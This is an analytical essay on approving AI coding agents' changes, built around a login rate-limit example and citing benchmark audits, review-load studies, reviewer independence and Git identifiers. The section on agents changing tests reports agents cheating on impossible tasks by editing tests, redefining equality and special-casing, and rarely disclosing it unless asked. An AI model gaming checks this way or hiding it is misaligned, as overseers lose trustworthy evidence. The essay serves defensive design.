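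| Released | A reading of the new digest on every server process | The same reading, a health check, error logs for a set period, and a trial of the limit on a test account |

MewDesign already collects most of the evidence in the last row for the login limit when it releases to its test environment. Pang and colleagues describe one such release in which the program confirmed the identity of the running image, checked that the service had not restarted, got a successful response from its public port, found no blocking errors in the logs over a limited period, and ran two end-to-end checks.

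Someone other than the agent should decide which column applies, because an agent could call the login limit change a small fix in good faith. A small company could use a protected list of directories, so that any change to the login code goes in the right-hand column whatever its title. The list will sometimes be wrong. For example, a spelling correction on the login page would need a staging run, which wastes an hour, but misjudging the login limit change would be much worse.

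The order in which a team gathers evidence affects how much it spends. In *Nidus*, an agent that designed circuits for reprogrammable chips repeatedly skipped the preliminary checks, and each failed run of the next step wasted $100 to $150 of cloud computing. The developers then made that step depend on the checks. For the shop, this means running the quick CI tests before using the staging environment.

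### What passing tests establish

Most of the evidence in the right-hand column comes from tests, which can lead a gate to pass a version it should have stopped (a false acceptance) or stop one it should have passed (a false rejection). OpenAI has found many flawed tests in two benchmarks that the industry used to measure coding agents.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real issues in open-source Python projects. An agent receives the issue and the old code, writes a change without seeing the tests, and succeeds if all the tests pass. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each candidate problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a later review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious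 flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that weren't in the issue. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests covered features beyond those in the issue. One issue describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a pull request that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

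The 59.4% comes from the hardest problems, which are likely to have more flawed tests. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500, of which 362 were not audited. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. That estimate was too low even if the audit found every flawed problem.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of those (27.4% of the collection) to be broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes the share as about 30%. Some of the faults made tests too lenient rather than too strict. The engineers most often chose "low-coverage tests",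 which let an incomplete solution pass, for 9.4% of the collection, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI sells models whose scores depend on these tests, so it has an interest in the matter, but it has published examples from the earlier audit that anyone can check.

These percentages don't carry over to a company's own test suite. A benchmark reuses tests written for one particular solution and hides them from anyone attempting a different one. A company's agent can usually read the tests and use the function name they call. False acceptance is the more likely problem there, especially when no test runs the new code.

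*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,387 agent pull requests that changed program code and found that 50.4% changed no tests. Projects merged 1,692 of those 2,211. In the merged pull requests, existing tests ran only 61.5% of the added lines in Java and 27.0% in Python, according to the summary of that work in *Testing with Coding Agents*. Passing tests in the Python projects therefore gave no evidence about nearly three quarters of the added lines. Even the covered lines may go unchecked, since coverage counts any line a test runs, whether or not the test checks the outcome.

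Old tests can also keep passing when they no longer check the updated behaviour. *Testing with Coding Agents* cites an experiment in which Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode repaired failing tests but did worst with tests like these. The agents respond to failures, so they have nothing to respond to when an outdated test passes.

A trial by DryRun Security, which sells code-review software, closely parallels the login limit case. Three agents each built two applications from scratch. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) reports that every codebase contained a rate limiter, but none of the agents had connected it to the application. A test that calls the rate limiter directly would pass, even though an attacker at the login page would face no limit. The shop's probe avoids this problem because it sends its attempts to the running servers,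 as an attacker would.

A test may also check a real property that is weaker than the one people care about. Researchers at Northwestern University gave agents 112 security bugs and checked each patch against the input that had crashed the program and against the tests that the project's maintainers wrote for their own repair. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that the newest of three Claude models stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the maintainers' tests in only about 61%. One patch for the programming language PHP stopped the crash by returning an error for any unusual input, which also broke some calls that PHP is supposed to handle. In Koch's terms, "no longer crashes" and "still does its job" are separate required properties, and the crash test's profile includes only the first.

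The most direct comparison between passing tests and expert judgement comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do (METR, 2026). It asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues, as if they were ordinary pull requests. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

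The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. After this correction, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the automated tests (standard error 2.7). Without the correction, the difference is 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

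Some refusals were about style or the project's conventions, but in others the patch broke different code or failed to solve the issue, even though it passed the tests. The agents were at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and couldn't respond to comments, but they also benefited because METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may well do better. Maintainers also turned down almost a third of the human-written patches, which their own projects had once accepted. Review is therefore noisy evidence too, and a gate that requires it in addition to tests still doesn't provide certainty.

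### When the agent can change the test

Tests can be weak or badly aimed, but a coding agent can also tamper with them, because it normally has write access to the whole repository, including the tests that judge its work. If its login limit fails the test for a sixth wrong password, the agent can fix the counter or change the six in the test to sixteen, and CI passes in both cases.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents take such shortcuts in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered benchmark tests to contradict the written specification and told the agents to follow the specification. A solution that does so cannot pass the altered tests, so every pass is a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which a single expected value had been made wrong, but only 2.9% of short algorithm problems altered in the same way. The Claude models of that time cheated mostly by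 editing the tests, which the instructions forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods, such as redefining "equal" so that every comparison succeeds, or special-casing, in which the code recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer.

Those models are old now, and later evidence on editing is more reassuring. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave three newer Claude models impossible versions of the algorithm problems. Some still cheated, but always by special-casing, and none left an edited test behind. The study is small, has one author, and used the kind of task on which cheating had already been rarer. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four agents removed 101 assertion lines (the lines that compare a result with the right answer) from existing tests over 504 steps of work. But no agent's version passed its own tests while failing the original ones. These tasks were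 possible, so the agents had less reason to cheat.

Forbidding all changes to test files would block a lot of legitimate work. The agents in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* edited test files in 445 of the 504 steps because the task called for new tests. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) offers narrower definitions of tampering that a program can apply. Assertion removal means that a test that existed before the agent started has lost all its original assertion lines. Test skipping means that the agent has marked an existing test, or a whole file of tests, to be skipped or to count as an expected failure. Tests that the agent wrote are exempt. These rules catch little beyond crude tampering. Neither applies if the agent weakens one of a test's two assertions, and they also miss special-casing, which leaves the tests unchanged.

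Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. When agents could read the tests but their edits to them were undone before scoring, legitimate performance held up and editing no longer worked as a way to cheat, though special-casing continued. Hiding the tests altogether brought successful cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the ordinary, solvable tasks. OpenAI's audit suggests this is partly because an agent can't guess that a hidden test needs a function called get_annotation. Hidden tests are therefore safest when they use only what the specification mentions, such as the login page and its response.

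Some models cheat less when they can stop and flag a faulty task for a human. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating on tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Ghosh found that models which had special-cased their code nearly always admitted it when asked for a final report, but rarely mentioned it otherwise. A gate shouldn't rely on these admissions, but asking for a report takes little effort and helps the reviewer decide what to check.

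The stronger remedy is to freeze the tests and criteria before the check begins. Koch freezes a baseline $(R, C, \rho, \pi, P)$, which consists of the requirements $R$, the acceptance criteria $C$, the risk level $\rho$, a digest $\pi$ that identifies the policy, and the source profiles $P$. A proposed change to a criterion goes to someone with authority and is then tested on held-out cases before it can apply to a later round.

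For the login limit, the shop could keep its acceptance tests and CI configuration in a separate repository that the agent's account can read but not write. When the check of commit B starts, the CI server records the digest of that repository and runs the acceptance tests from the protected copy against the program code from B. The agent's own tests also run, as extra evidence. The CI configuration needs protection too, because an agent that can edit it could make the whole job skip itself without changing any tests, and GitHub would accept that. To make special-casing harder, the tests can generate new account names for every run and vary the order in which they contact the three processes.

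Frozen tests will sometimes block a correct change. Suppose an old test enters ten wrong passwords, then the right one, and checks that the customer gets in. This was correct before the limit, but commit B is meant to change it. If the agent edited the test, the diff would look the same as tampering. Under the frozen baseline, the agent has to report the conflict, the owner withdraws the old test, and B is checked again from the start with the new set of tests. The delay may be an hour or a weekend, depending on how quickly the owner responds.

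Freezing the tests also preserves their gaps. The shop's plan limits each account to five failed logins a minute, but its acceptance tests try only the web page because the mobile login didn't exist when someone wrote them. They would all pass on the merged result while the mobile app accepted unlimited guesses. Koch says the ladder can't catch faulty requirements. In this case the requirement is right but the tests don't fully cover it, and a reviewer can discover that by comparing the plan with the list of tests.

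## Review and approval are different acts, and who may perform them

A reviewer examines a version and reports findings. Approval is a decision, by someone with authority, that the team may take one named action on one exact version. For example, a reviewer may compare the plan with the acceptance tests and find that none of the tests covers the mobile login. Someone still has to decide whether the shop ships the merged result, ships only the web limit for now, or waits.

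Review and approval can each happen without the other. Suppose the reviewer reads all of commit B and finds nothing wrong, but the shop's owner won't release it this week because the support desk is closed and customers who lock themselves out would have nobody to call. Commit B then has a review but no approval. If attackers were already guessing passwords, the owner might approve the release before anyone had read the code. The owner can also approve a commit after the reviewer finds a problem, for example by accepting that the new database table slows each login by a few milliseconds.

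A review fails when it misses a fault, but an approval can fail even if the code is perfect, because the person who gave it had no authority over that action or had a different version in mind. For example, approval to merge commit B does not include permission to release it to customers.

GitHub's interface blurs the distinction between review and approval, since the form for submitting a review also has the option that counts as an approval. The company now separates the two acts for its own reviewing model, Copilot (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, GitHub, 2026). Each Copilot review includes an "approval assessment", an opinion on whether the pull request is ready, which doesn't count towards the approvals a repository requires. A separate setting, off by default, lets Copilot submit approvals that do count. The model may read the same diff and reach the same opinion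 in both cases, but whoever controls the setting decides whether it can give an approval that counts.

### How separate is the reviewer?

Koch grades checkers by how far they stand from the author of the work.

| Class | Koch's definition | An example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| I0, self-check | The same agent in the same context | The agent rereads its diff before opening the pull request |
| I1, context-separated | A fresh context | A new session of the same model gets the diff without the earlier conversation |
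| I2, role-separated | A separate verifier role, with protected requirements and tests | A reviewing agent works from the accepted plan and the protected tests |
| I3, authority-separated | Someone with a confirmed identity who can't modify the work, the policy or the criteria | A colleague on the list of approvers who can't write to the agent's branch or the gate's rules |
| I4, organisationally independent | A separate qualified person, team or entity | An outside security firm tests the login page |

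Koch warns that a second model call does not reach I3 or I4 merely because it uses another prompt or another model. A new prompt or a fresh context changes the model's input, but I3 depends on what an account may do. If the second call runs under the coding agent's account, it can edit the branch it is judging, whichever company trained the model. Giving the reviewing model its own locked-down account would meet the technical half of I3, but the shop would still have to grant it the authority. I4 requires a separate qualified team to be responsible for the judgement, which no prompt can supply.

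Koch sets the minimum class for each critical claim rather than for the whole task. For the login limit, I2 might be enough for the claim that "the server refuses a sixth attempt", but the claim that "the business accepts that some customers will lock themselves out" needs a person with authority.

How much the lower steps improve a review is uncertain. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then compared reviews from the session that wrote the material, from fresh sessions of the same model and from other models. Fresh sessions scored 28.6% and the original session 27.1% on a measure that balances errors found against false alarms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A fresh session and a GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh sessions of the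 original model. But this pair did not clearly beat two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, scored no higher than the same-model reviews.

In one of the study's same-session runs, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song excluded that run. The other same-model records also lack the model's raw output. The comparison between the original and the fresh session relies on those records, so it deserves less weight than the comparison of outside reviewers, whose raw output survives.

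### When two reviewers share a blind spot

Suppose a gate opens only if two reviewers both accept a version. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the shares of wrong versions that each accepts. If one reviewer's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, the pair accepts a share $f_1 f_2$. Otherwise there is a gap between that product and what actually happens, which Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, define as the excess joint error:

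$$D = P(\text{both accept} \mid \text{wrong}) - f_1 f_2.$$

Moving the product to the other side gives the false-acceptance rate of the pair:

$$P(\text{both accept} \mid \text{wrong}) = f_1 f_2 + D.$$

Suppose two reviewers each accept 10% of wrong versions. With $D = 0$, the pair accepts $0.10 \times 0.10 = 1\%$ of them. Out of 1,000 wrong versions, the first reviewer passes 100 and the second passes 10 of those. With $D = 0.05$, the second reviewer passes 60 of the same 100, so the pair accepts 6%. Six times as many wrong versions get through, although each reviewer's own error rate is unchanged. At these rates $D$ can't exceed 0.09, the value at which both reviewers accept exactly the same wrong versions and the second catches nothing the first missed.

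A second reviewer also stops more good versions. If each reviewer independently refuses 10% of good versions, the gate refuses 19% of them. Shared errors help here, because a second reviewer who refuses the same good versions as the first adds less delay.

Gao and colleagues estimated $D$ on code. They had small models judge 2,700 revisions of short Python functions, used hidden tests to determine which revisions were wrong, and set each model's threshold so that it accepted 70% of the revisions. For two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, $D$ was 0.060, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.133. About 30% of the revisions were wrong, which implies that each model accepted 10% to 12% of the wrong ones. Both models accepted about 7% of the wrong revisions, compared with the roughly 1% expected if their errors were independent.

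The researchers also paired the larger Qwen model with DeepSeek-Coder, from another company. The correlation between their errors was close to zero (0.021, where 1 would mean identical mistakes), though the interval around it was wide. But DeepSeek-Coder accepted more than half of the wrong revisions, so the same arithmetic gives about 6% for this pair. A team that chooses a second reviewer only because it differs from the first may gain almost nothing.

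Those are small models and short functions. Studies of larger models also find shared errors, but on other tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong options. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. The two best models on the market are therefore likely to share more of their errors, but better models also have a lower $f$, so pairing them may still let fewer faults through.

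Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Their average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine votes worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of their accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Ten open-weight judges did slightly better in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), with an effective size of 3.51, but differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not remove the shared errors. These numbers don't transfer to code review, where a reviewer looks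 for faults instead of choosing among a few labels. They do make $D = 0$ a poor default assumption.

For commit A, a second model's review might well have relied on the same assumption that the shop runs one server process, since nothing in the diff contradicts it. The staging probe doesn't depend on that assumption because it tries all three processes. A check that uses a different method is more likely to have a low $D$ than another review of the same diff.

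### May the person who set the task approve the result?

Requiring a second party guards against deliberate misuse as well as honest mistakes. Accountants have long had one person request a payment and another release it. Security standards call this separation of duties, meaning that nobody should control every step of a consequential action. A task owner who could tell a coding agent what to write and then approve the result would get around this rule. She could put any code she liked into production alone, and the pull request would still show an author and a separate approver.

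When a repository requires approvals, the person who asked GitHub's Copilot for a change can't supply one of them. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says the requester may still submit an approval, but it doesn't count towards the required number, so someone else must approve before the merge. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says the requester "cannot approve" at all, because the change needs an independent review. The rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals.

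The rule lets the requester review the change but doesn't count her approval. Someone might object that she knows best what she wanted. That is a good reason to have her review the change, and her findings are as useful as anyone's.

The shop's reviewer is a harder case. She pointed out the fault in commit A, and if she also told the agent to move the counter into a database, she helped to design commit B. She didn't set the task, so GitHub's rule lets her approval count. Two people have then been involved, which addresses the risk of an insider acting alone. But she is less likely to notice a flaw in her own idea, so for a change to the login code the shop might ask a third person to review the counter.

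SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements for protecting software against tampering. Its top level for source code requires two-party review, in which two trusted people must agree to a change before it enters a protected branch. They can be the submitter and one reviewer, or two reviewers, but an agent can't be one of the two. If the owner asked for the login limit but never looked at the code, counting her as the submitter meets the rule only nominally, and a careful team would have two people read the diff. Copilot's optional approvals can't replace the second person's either, because a repository that requires one approval and accepts Copilot's could merge a programmer's change without anyone else being involved.

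CM-3 is the change-control entry in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It uses separate verbs for reviewing a change and deciding on it. An organisation that follows CM-3 first decides which types of change to control, and may leave some out. It reviews each proposed change of the controlled types and approves or rejects it with explicit regard to security and privacy. It also records the decisions, carries out the approved changes, keeps the records and monitors the process. A different entry, AC-5, covers separation of duties.

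### Does the second person read the code?

Requiring approval helps only if the approver examines the change first. Engineers disagree about what to do when agents produce more changes than people can read.

One side holds that a person must answer for every consequential change. After a break-in, the shop needs someone who knew what she was approving and can explain why. The decision also depends partly on things that aren't in the code, such as how many locked-out customers the shop should accept in return for fewer stolen accounts, and a model that gets this wrong faces no consequences.

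The other side replies that when agents submit many changes, people approve them without reading. An agent's pull requests look tidy, pass their tests and are usually fine, so by the twentieth of the day the reviewer is approving by reflex, and the name on the record gives a false impression of careful review. On this view, written policy and automatic checks should decide most cases, since they work the same way however many changes there are.

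The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
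|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times) |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests where a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comments. The share of pull requests that undo earlier work fell slightly. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, a change He and colleagues call essentially flat.

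This is good evidence that human attention per change fell, and some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It can't show that the remaining human reviews were as good as before, or that automated reviews made up for the lost attention. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality when the rule for merging has become more lenient. A revert happens only after someone notices a problem, and a limit that allows fifteen guesses a minute instead of five might go unnoticed for years. Revert counts also leave out incidents, slow decay and faults that people fix with a new change. He and colleagues acknowledge this, and don't rule out hidden defects or rising maintenance costs. The revert rate could also have stayed flat because the company's human reviews had never caught many serious faults.

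An approval without comments does not prove that nobody read the code, since a careful reader may have nothing to add. When the researchers compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. The company had generous AI budgets and many new repositories, and its managers were pushing for volume.

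Evidence from public repositories is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. Among operators of agent fleets, the share of pull requests that another person formally reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% among repositories that stayed active. The general gap in review rates between AI and other pull requests, a median of 8.1 points, disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, even though projects merged them faster.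 Comment counts are a rough measure of human attention, because bots write many of the comments, including about half at the company He and colleagues studied.

The disagreement is partly about how much time a reviewer has for each change. Suppose the shop's reviewer has ten hours a week for 60 pull requests, or ten minutes each. If agents double the number, she has five minutes each. If policy settles 80% of the 120 without her, she has 25 minutes for each of the remaining 24. The second side is right that this is a better use of her time, provided the policy sorts the changes correctly. If it wrongly exempts a risky change from her review, no human reads that change. This is why the list of protected directories matters more as the automatic share grows, and why He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human approval and to monitor the code that people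 no longer review.

Requiring a named person to answer for an approval still makes sense despite the evidence that reviewers skim, but only for changes where someone will want that answer. Requiring a named approver for every spelling correction uses up attention that people need for changes like the login limit. The shop can approve spelling corrections under a policy, whose author answers for them, and require a named approver for anything that touches logins.

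### Autonomy in steps

A team can also let an agent do more as its record improves. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes five levels of permission, each granted for a particular class of task.

| Level | The agent may | The human's role | Evidence required beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | propose code | applies every change | none |
| L1 | edit files in a workspace | approves the steps | a log that separates edits that succeeded from edits merely requested; the rate of unverified work, shown to the human |
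| L2 | edit and hand back without approval at each step | reviews only unverified or contested claims | every claim verified or flagged; unverified work below a set rate; no leaked passwords or keys |
| L3 | run several sessions and sub-agents that build on each other | audits samples | digests that trace every hand-off; at least 95% of completion claims verified on reference tasks; alerts for contested claims |
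| L4 | merge and deploy within a policy | sets the policy and reviews the audit | a signed statement of origin for each artifact; enough tasks verified by independent tests; a log that can be replayed; automatic loss of the level if results worsen |

Nobody has tested these levels, but the proposal includes measurements of how far one agent was from meeting them. Khan and Kumar K S analysed 45 sessions in which a developer worked with Copilot. An estimated 23.4% of the episodes that changed code ended with no check after the last edit. Of the items the agent ticked off as complete after editing, only 42.2% had any check between the edit and the tick, far below the 95% for L3. Their program detects that a check ran but not whether it passed, so the share with a passing check may be even lower. The data cover one developer and one product, and would miss any test the developer ran by hand outside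 the agent's session.

An autonomy level determines who may approve a type of change, but it isn't evidence about a particular version. An L4 agent with a perfect record can still write commit A, so the gate for the login limit would still need the probe's result. Levels also have to be specific to a task class, because a hundred correct spelling fixes are little evidence of how an agent handles concurrent logins.

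### Releasing without a pass

Koch distinguishes five decisions for cases where the evidence is missing or unfavourable, one of which is waiving the staging probe. People tend to lump the five together as "exceptions".

| Decision | What it does | An example for the login limit | Can the release go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Suspends a criterion for a limited scope and time | No staging probe for this release, valid until midnight | Yes |
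| Concession | Accepts a known nonconformity in one case | The limit resets after 55 seconds instead of 60, and the owner ships it | Yes |
| Dispensation | Changes when an obligation falls due, but not its content | The probe must run within 24 hours after the release | Yes |
| Residual-risk acceptance | Accepts a possible consequence | Someone may lock customers out on purpose by typing wrong passwords | Only if the required checks have passed or have their own exception |
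| Deferral | Leaves the work unresolved | The team will look at the probe next week | No |

A dispensation and a deferral are the easiest to confuse because both postpone the probe, but only a dispensation permits the release, and it sets a deadline. The owner can also accept the risk that customers may be locked out, but this doesn't turn a failed probe into a passed one or remove the need to run a missing one.

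An emergency release is an approval under time pressure, together with whichever exceptions the situation calls for, rather than a sixth kind. Suppose that at two in the morning attackers are trying thousands of passwords on the shop's web page. A rollback, usually the quickest remedy, wouldn't help because no earlier version limits login attempts. Commit B has passed CI, but the staging environment is down and the second approver is asleep. The engineer on call, whom the shop has authorised to act alone in an attack, waives the probe for this release, grants a dispensation that moves the second approval to ten o'clock, and approves deployment of the image built from B.

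The gate records "waived" for the probe and "due at 10:00" for the second approval, along with the engineer's name, her reason and the time each exception expires. Koch lets nobody waive the match with the exact version, the identity of the person deciding, or the integrity of the decision record and the gate, even at night. Without these requirements, the shop couldn't establish in the morning what it had released or who had permitted it.

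If the probe runs the next day and passes, the shop adds a new record with its own timestamp and leaves "waived" in place. Overwriting it would make the decision made that night look better informed than it was, and would prevent the shop from learning whether releases with waivers go wrong more often than others. The shop can also use these records to see how often people take the emergency route. If they use it every week, the ordinary route is probably too slow and engineers are probably using the emergency route to avoid it.

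## What counts as the same change

Even an emergency approval has to match the exact version, so a gate needs a rule for deciding whether two versions are the same. Comparing commit hashes can be too strict. If the agent corrects a spelling mistake in the message of commit B, Git creates a commit with a new hash, although no file has changed. Comparing pull request numbers is too loose, because it treats commits A and B as one version.

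Programs settle the question by comparing identifiers. An identifier is a function $h$ that turns a version into a short string, and two versions count as the same when their strings match. Whether that is good enough depends on the claim that someone wants to carry over from one version to the other. For a claim $q$, such as "an account gets no sixth guess within a minute", the identifier is safe if, for any versions $v$ and $w$,

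$$h(v) = h(w) \Rightarrow q(v) = q(w).$$

An unsafe identifier leads to false acceptances. Even with a safe one, people have to repeat reviews and tests unnecessarily if the identifier changes when the claim doesn't.

### Five identifiers and how to compute them

Each of these commands computes one identifier for the login limit.

```
git diff M1 B | git patch-id --stable   # text of the diff
git rev-parse B                         # commit hash
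git rev-parse B^{tree}                  # source tree
git merge-tree --write-tree M2 B        # tree after merging
sha256sum shop-image.tar                # built program
```

The first command produces a patch ID, which Git's manual defines as a sum of hashes of the file diffs. Git takes the diff of each file, removes the line numbers and, by default, all whitespace, and hashes what remains. The ID therefore usually stays the same when someone inserts lines higher up in the same file. The hash does include the unchanged lines that the diff shows around each edit. Git's developers intended the command mainly for finding duplicate commits, where ignoring a few spaces does little harm.

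Git can also compare diffs for a human reader. Its range-diff command takes two versions of a series of commits and matches the old commits to the new ones. It makes a diff of the two diffs for every possible pair and scores the pair by the number of lines in the result. It then picks the set of pairs with the lowest total score, allowing for commits that someone added or dropped. Ten old and ten new commits need 20 diffs and 100 comparisons. If the agent's two commits move to a newer base unaltered, their total score is zero. The comparison covers the author and the message as well as the code. The output may change between versions of Git and, according to Git's manual, is "not intended to be machine-readable".

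The hash of the source tree, unlike the commit hash, covers only the names, permissions and contents of the files. Two commits with identical files therefore have the same tree hash, regardless of how they were made.

The fourth command merges B into M2 without changing either branch and prints the hash of the resulting tree. Anyone can compute that tree before deciding, but not the hash of the merge commit, which depends on the time of the merge. The last command computes the digest of the exported image.

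### What alters each identifier

Two events in the table below, squashing and rebasing, rewrite history. Squashing replaces several commits with one that contains all their edits. Rebasing reapplies a branch's commits on top of a newer commit of the main line. A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new build. The merged tree results from merging the branch into the latest main line, and the image is built from that tree.

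| Event | Diff text | Commit hash of the head | Source tree of the head | Merged tree | Image digest | Can behaviour alter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits B's commit message | same | new | same | same | same, unless the build stores the commit hash or the time | no |
| Someone squashes A and B | same for the whole branch | new | same | same | same, with the same exception | no |
| Someone rebases the branch from M1 to M2 without conflicts | usually same | new | new | usually same | usually same, with the same exception | on the branch, yes; after merging, normally no |
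| The main line moves from M1 to M2 and the branch stays put | same | same | same | new | new | yes |
| The build fetches a newer library | same | same | same | same | new | yes |
| Someone switches a feature flag | same | same | same | same | same | yes |

In the rebase row, the branch gains M2's code, but the merged program normally stays the same because merging B into M2 would have combined the same edits. The results can differ in rare cases, because a rebase replays the commits one at a time while a merge compares only the end points.

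The library row applies when the shop's build instructions ask for "version 2 or later" and the publisher releases 2.5 overnight. Many teams list the exact version of each library in a lock file kept in the repository. Updating a library then requires editing that file, so the source tree changes too.

None of the five identifiers changes when a feature flag's value changes, if that value is stored outside the repository and the image, for example in a database. An approval that depends on a flag has to record the flag's value separately.

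### A clean merge that breaks the limit

If the two sides of a merge changed different lines that depend on each other, Git reports no conflict, but the result can still misbehave. Programmers call this a semantic merge conflict. The mobile login that ignores the limit is a mild case, since each login works as its author intended. It would be worse if M2 had also changed the shop's clock function to return milliseconds, which the mobile app expects, because the merge would then break the web limit as well.

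```python
# clock.py at M1
def now():
    return time.time()            # seconds

# clock.py at M2
def now():
    return time.time() * 1000     # milliseconds

# limit.py at B
WINDOW = 60

def refuse(failures):
    recent = [t for t in failures if now() - t < WINDOW]
    return len(recent) >= 5
```

On the agent's branch, the function rejects a guess when the account has had five failures in the past 60 seconds. In the merged program, the window is 60 milliseconds. An attacker can therefore send one guess every 12 milliseconds, or 5,000 a minute, without being rejected.

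Neither author was careless. The colleague could have corrected every use of the clock on the main line before changing it and still missed limit.py, which wasn't there yet. The clock still counted in seconds when the agent read it.

B's diff text, commit hash and source tree are the same as when the reviewer approved it. Only the merged tree and the image digest differ. They would also differ if M2 had just corrected a spelling mistake on the help page, so a new merged tree is a reason to test again, but not evidence of a fault.

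Testing the merged tree might not expose the fault either. The shop's CI tests can move the clock forward, and they would pass if they did this by replacing now() with a fake clock that counts in seconds. The staging probe uses the real clock, but it would also pass if it sent all six guesses within 60 milliseconds. If it sent one guess a second, the server would accept the sixth, which would expose the fault.

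Edwin Kempin described a similar risk when he changed Gerrit, a code-review system, to keep votes after a clean rebase. *Support copying of approvals on trivial rebase* gives the example of an author who swaps the order of two commits, so that one uses a method before it exists. Kempin accepted the risk because automated tools can't catch everything, and because keeping votes let authors make small edits in a long series of commits without losing the approvals on later commits.

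### Four spaces in Python

Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong to a condition. The two fragments below contain the same words and symbols in the same order.

```python
# The version that the reviewer approved
if wrong(password):
    if known_device:
        warn_customer()
    count_failure(account)

# A later version
if wrong(password):
    if known_device:
        warn_customer()
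        count_failure(account)
```

The first fragment counts every wrong password. The second counts only those from a device the customer has used before, so an attacker on a new computer can keep guessing without limit. If both versions add these lines to the same base, their default patch IDs are equal. A gate that compared those IDs would carry the approval over to the second version. The commit hash, the source tree and the merged tree would all differ between the two versions.

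In October 2022, Git contributor Jerry Zhang proposed a --verbatim option that keeps whitespace when computing a patch's ID. He argued that in languages where whitespace matters, a patch should get a new ID when its whitespace changes. Git has included the option since version 2.39 but still ignores whitespace by default.

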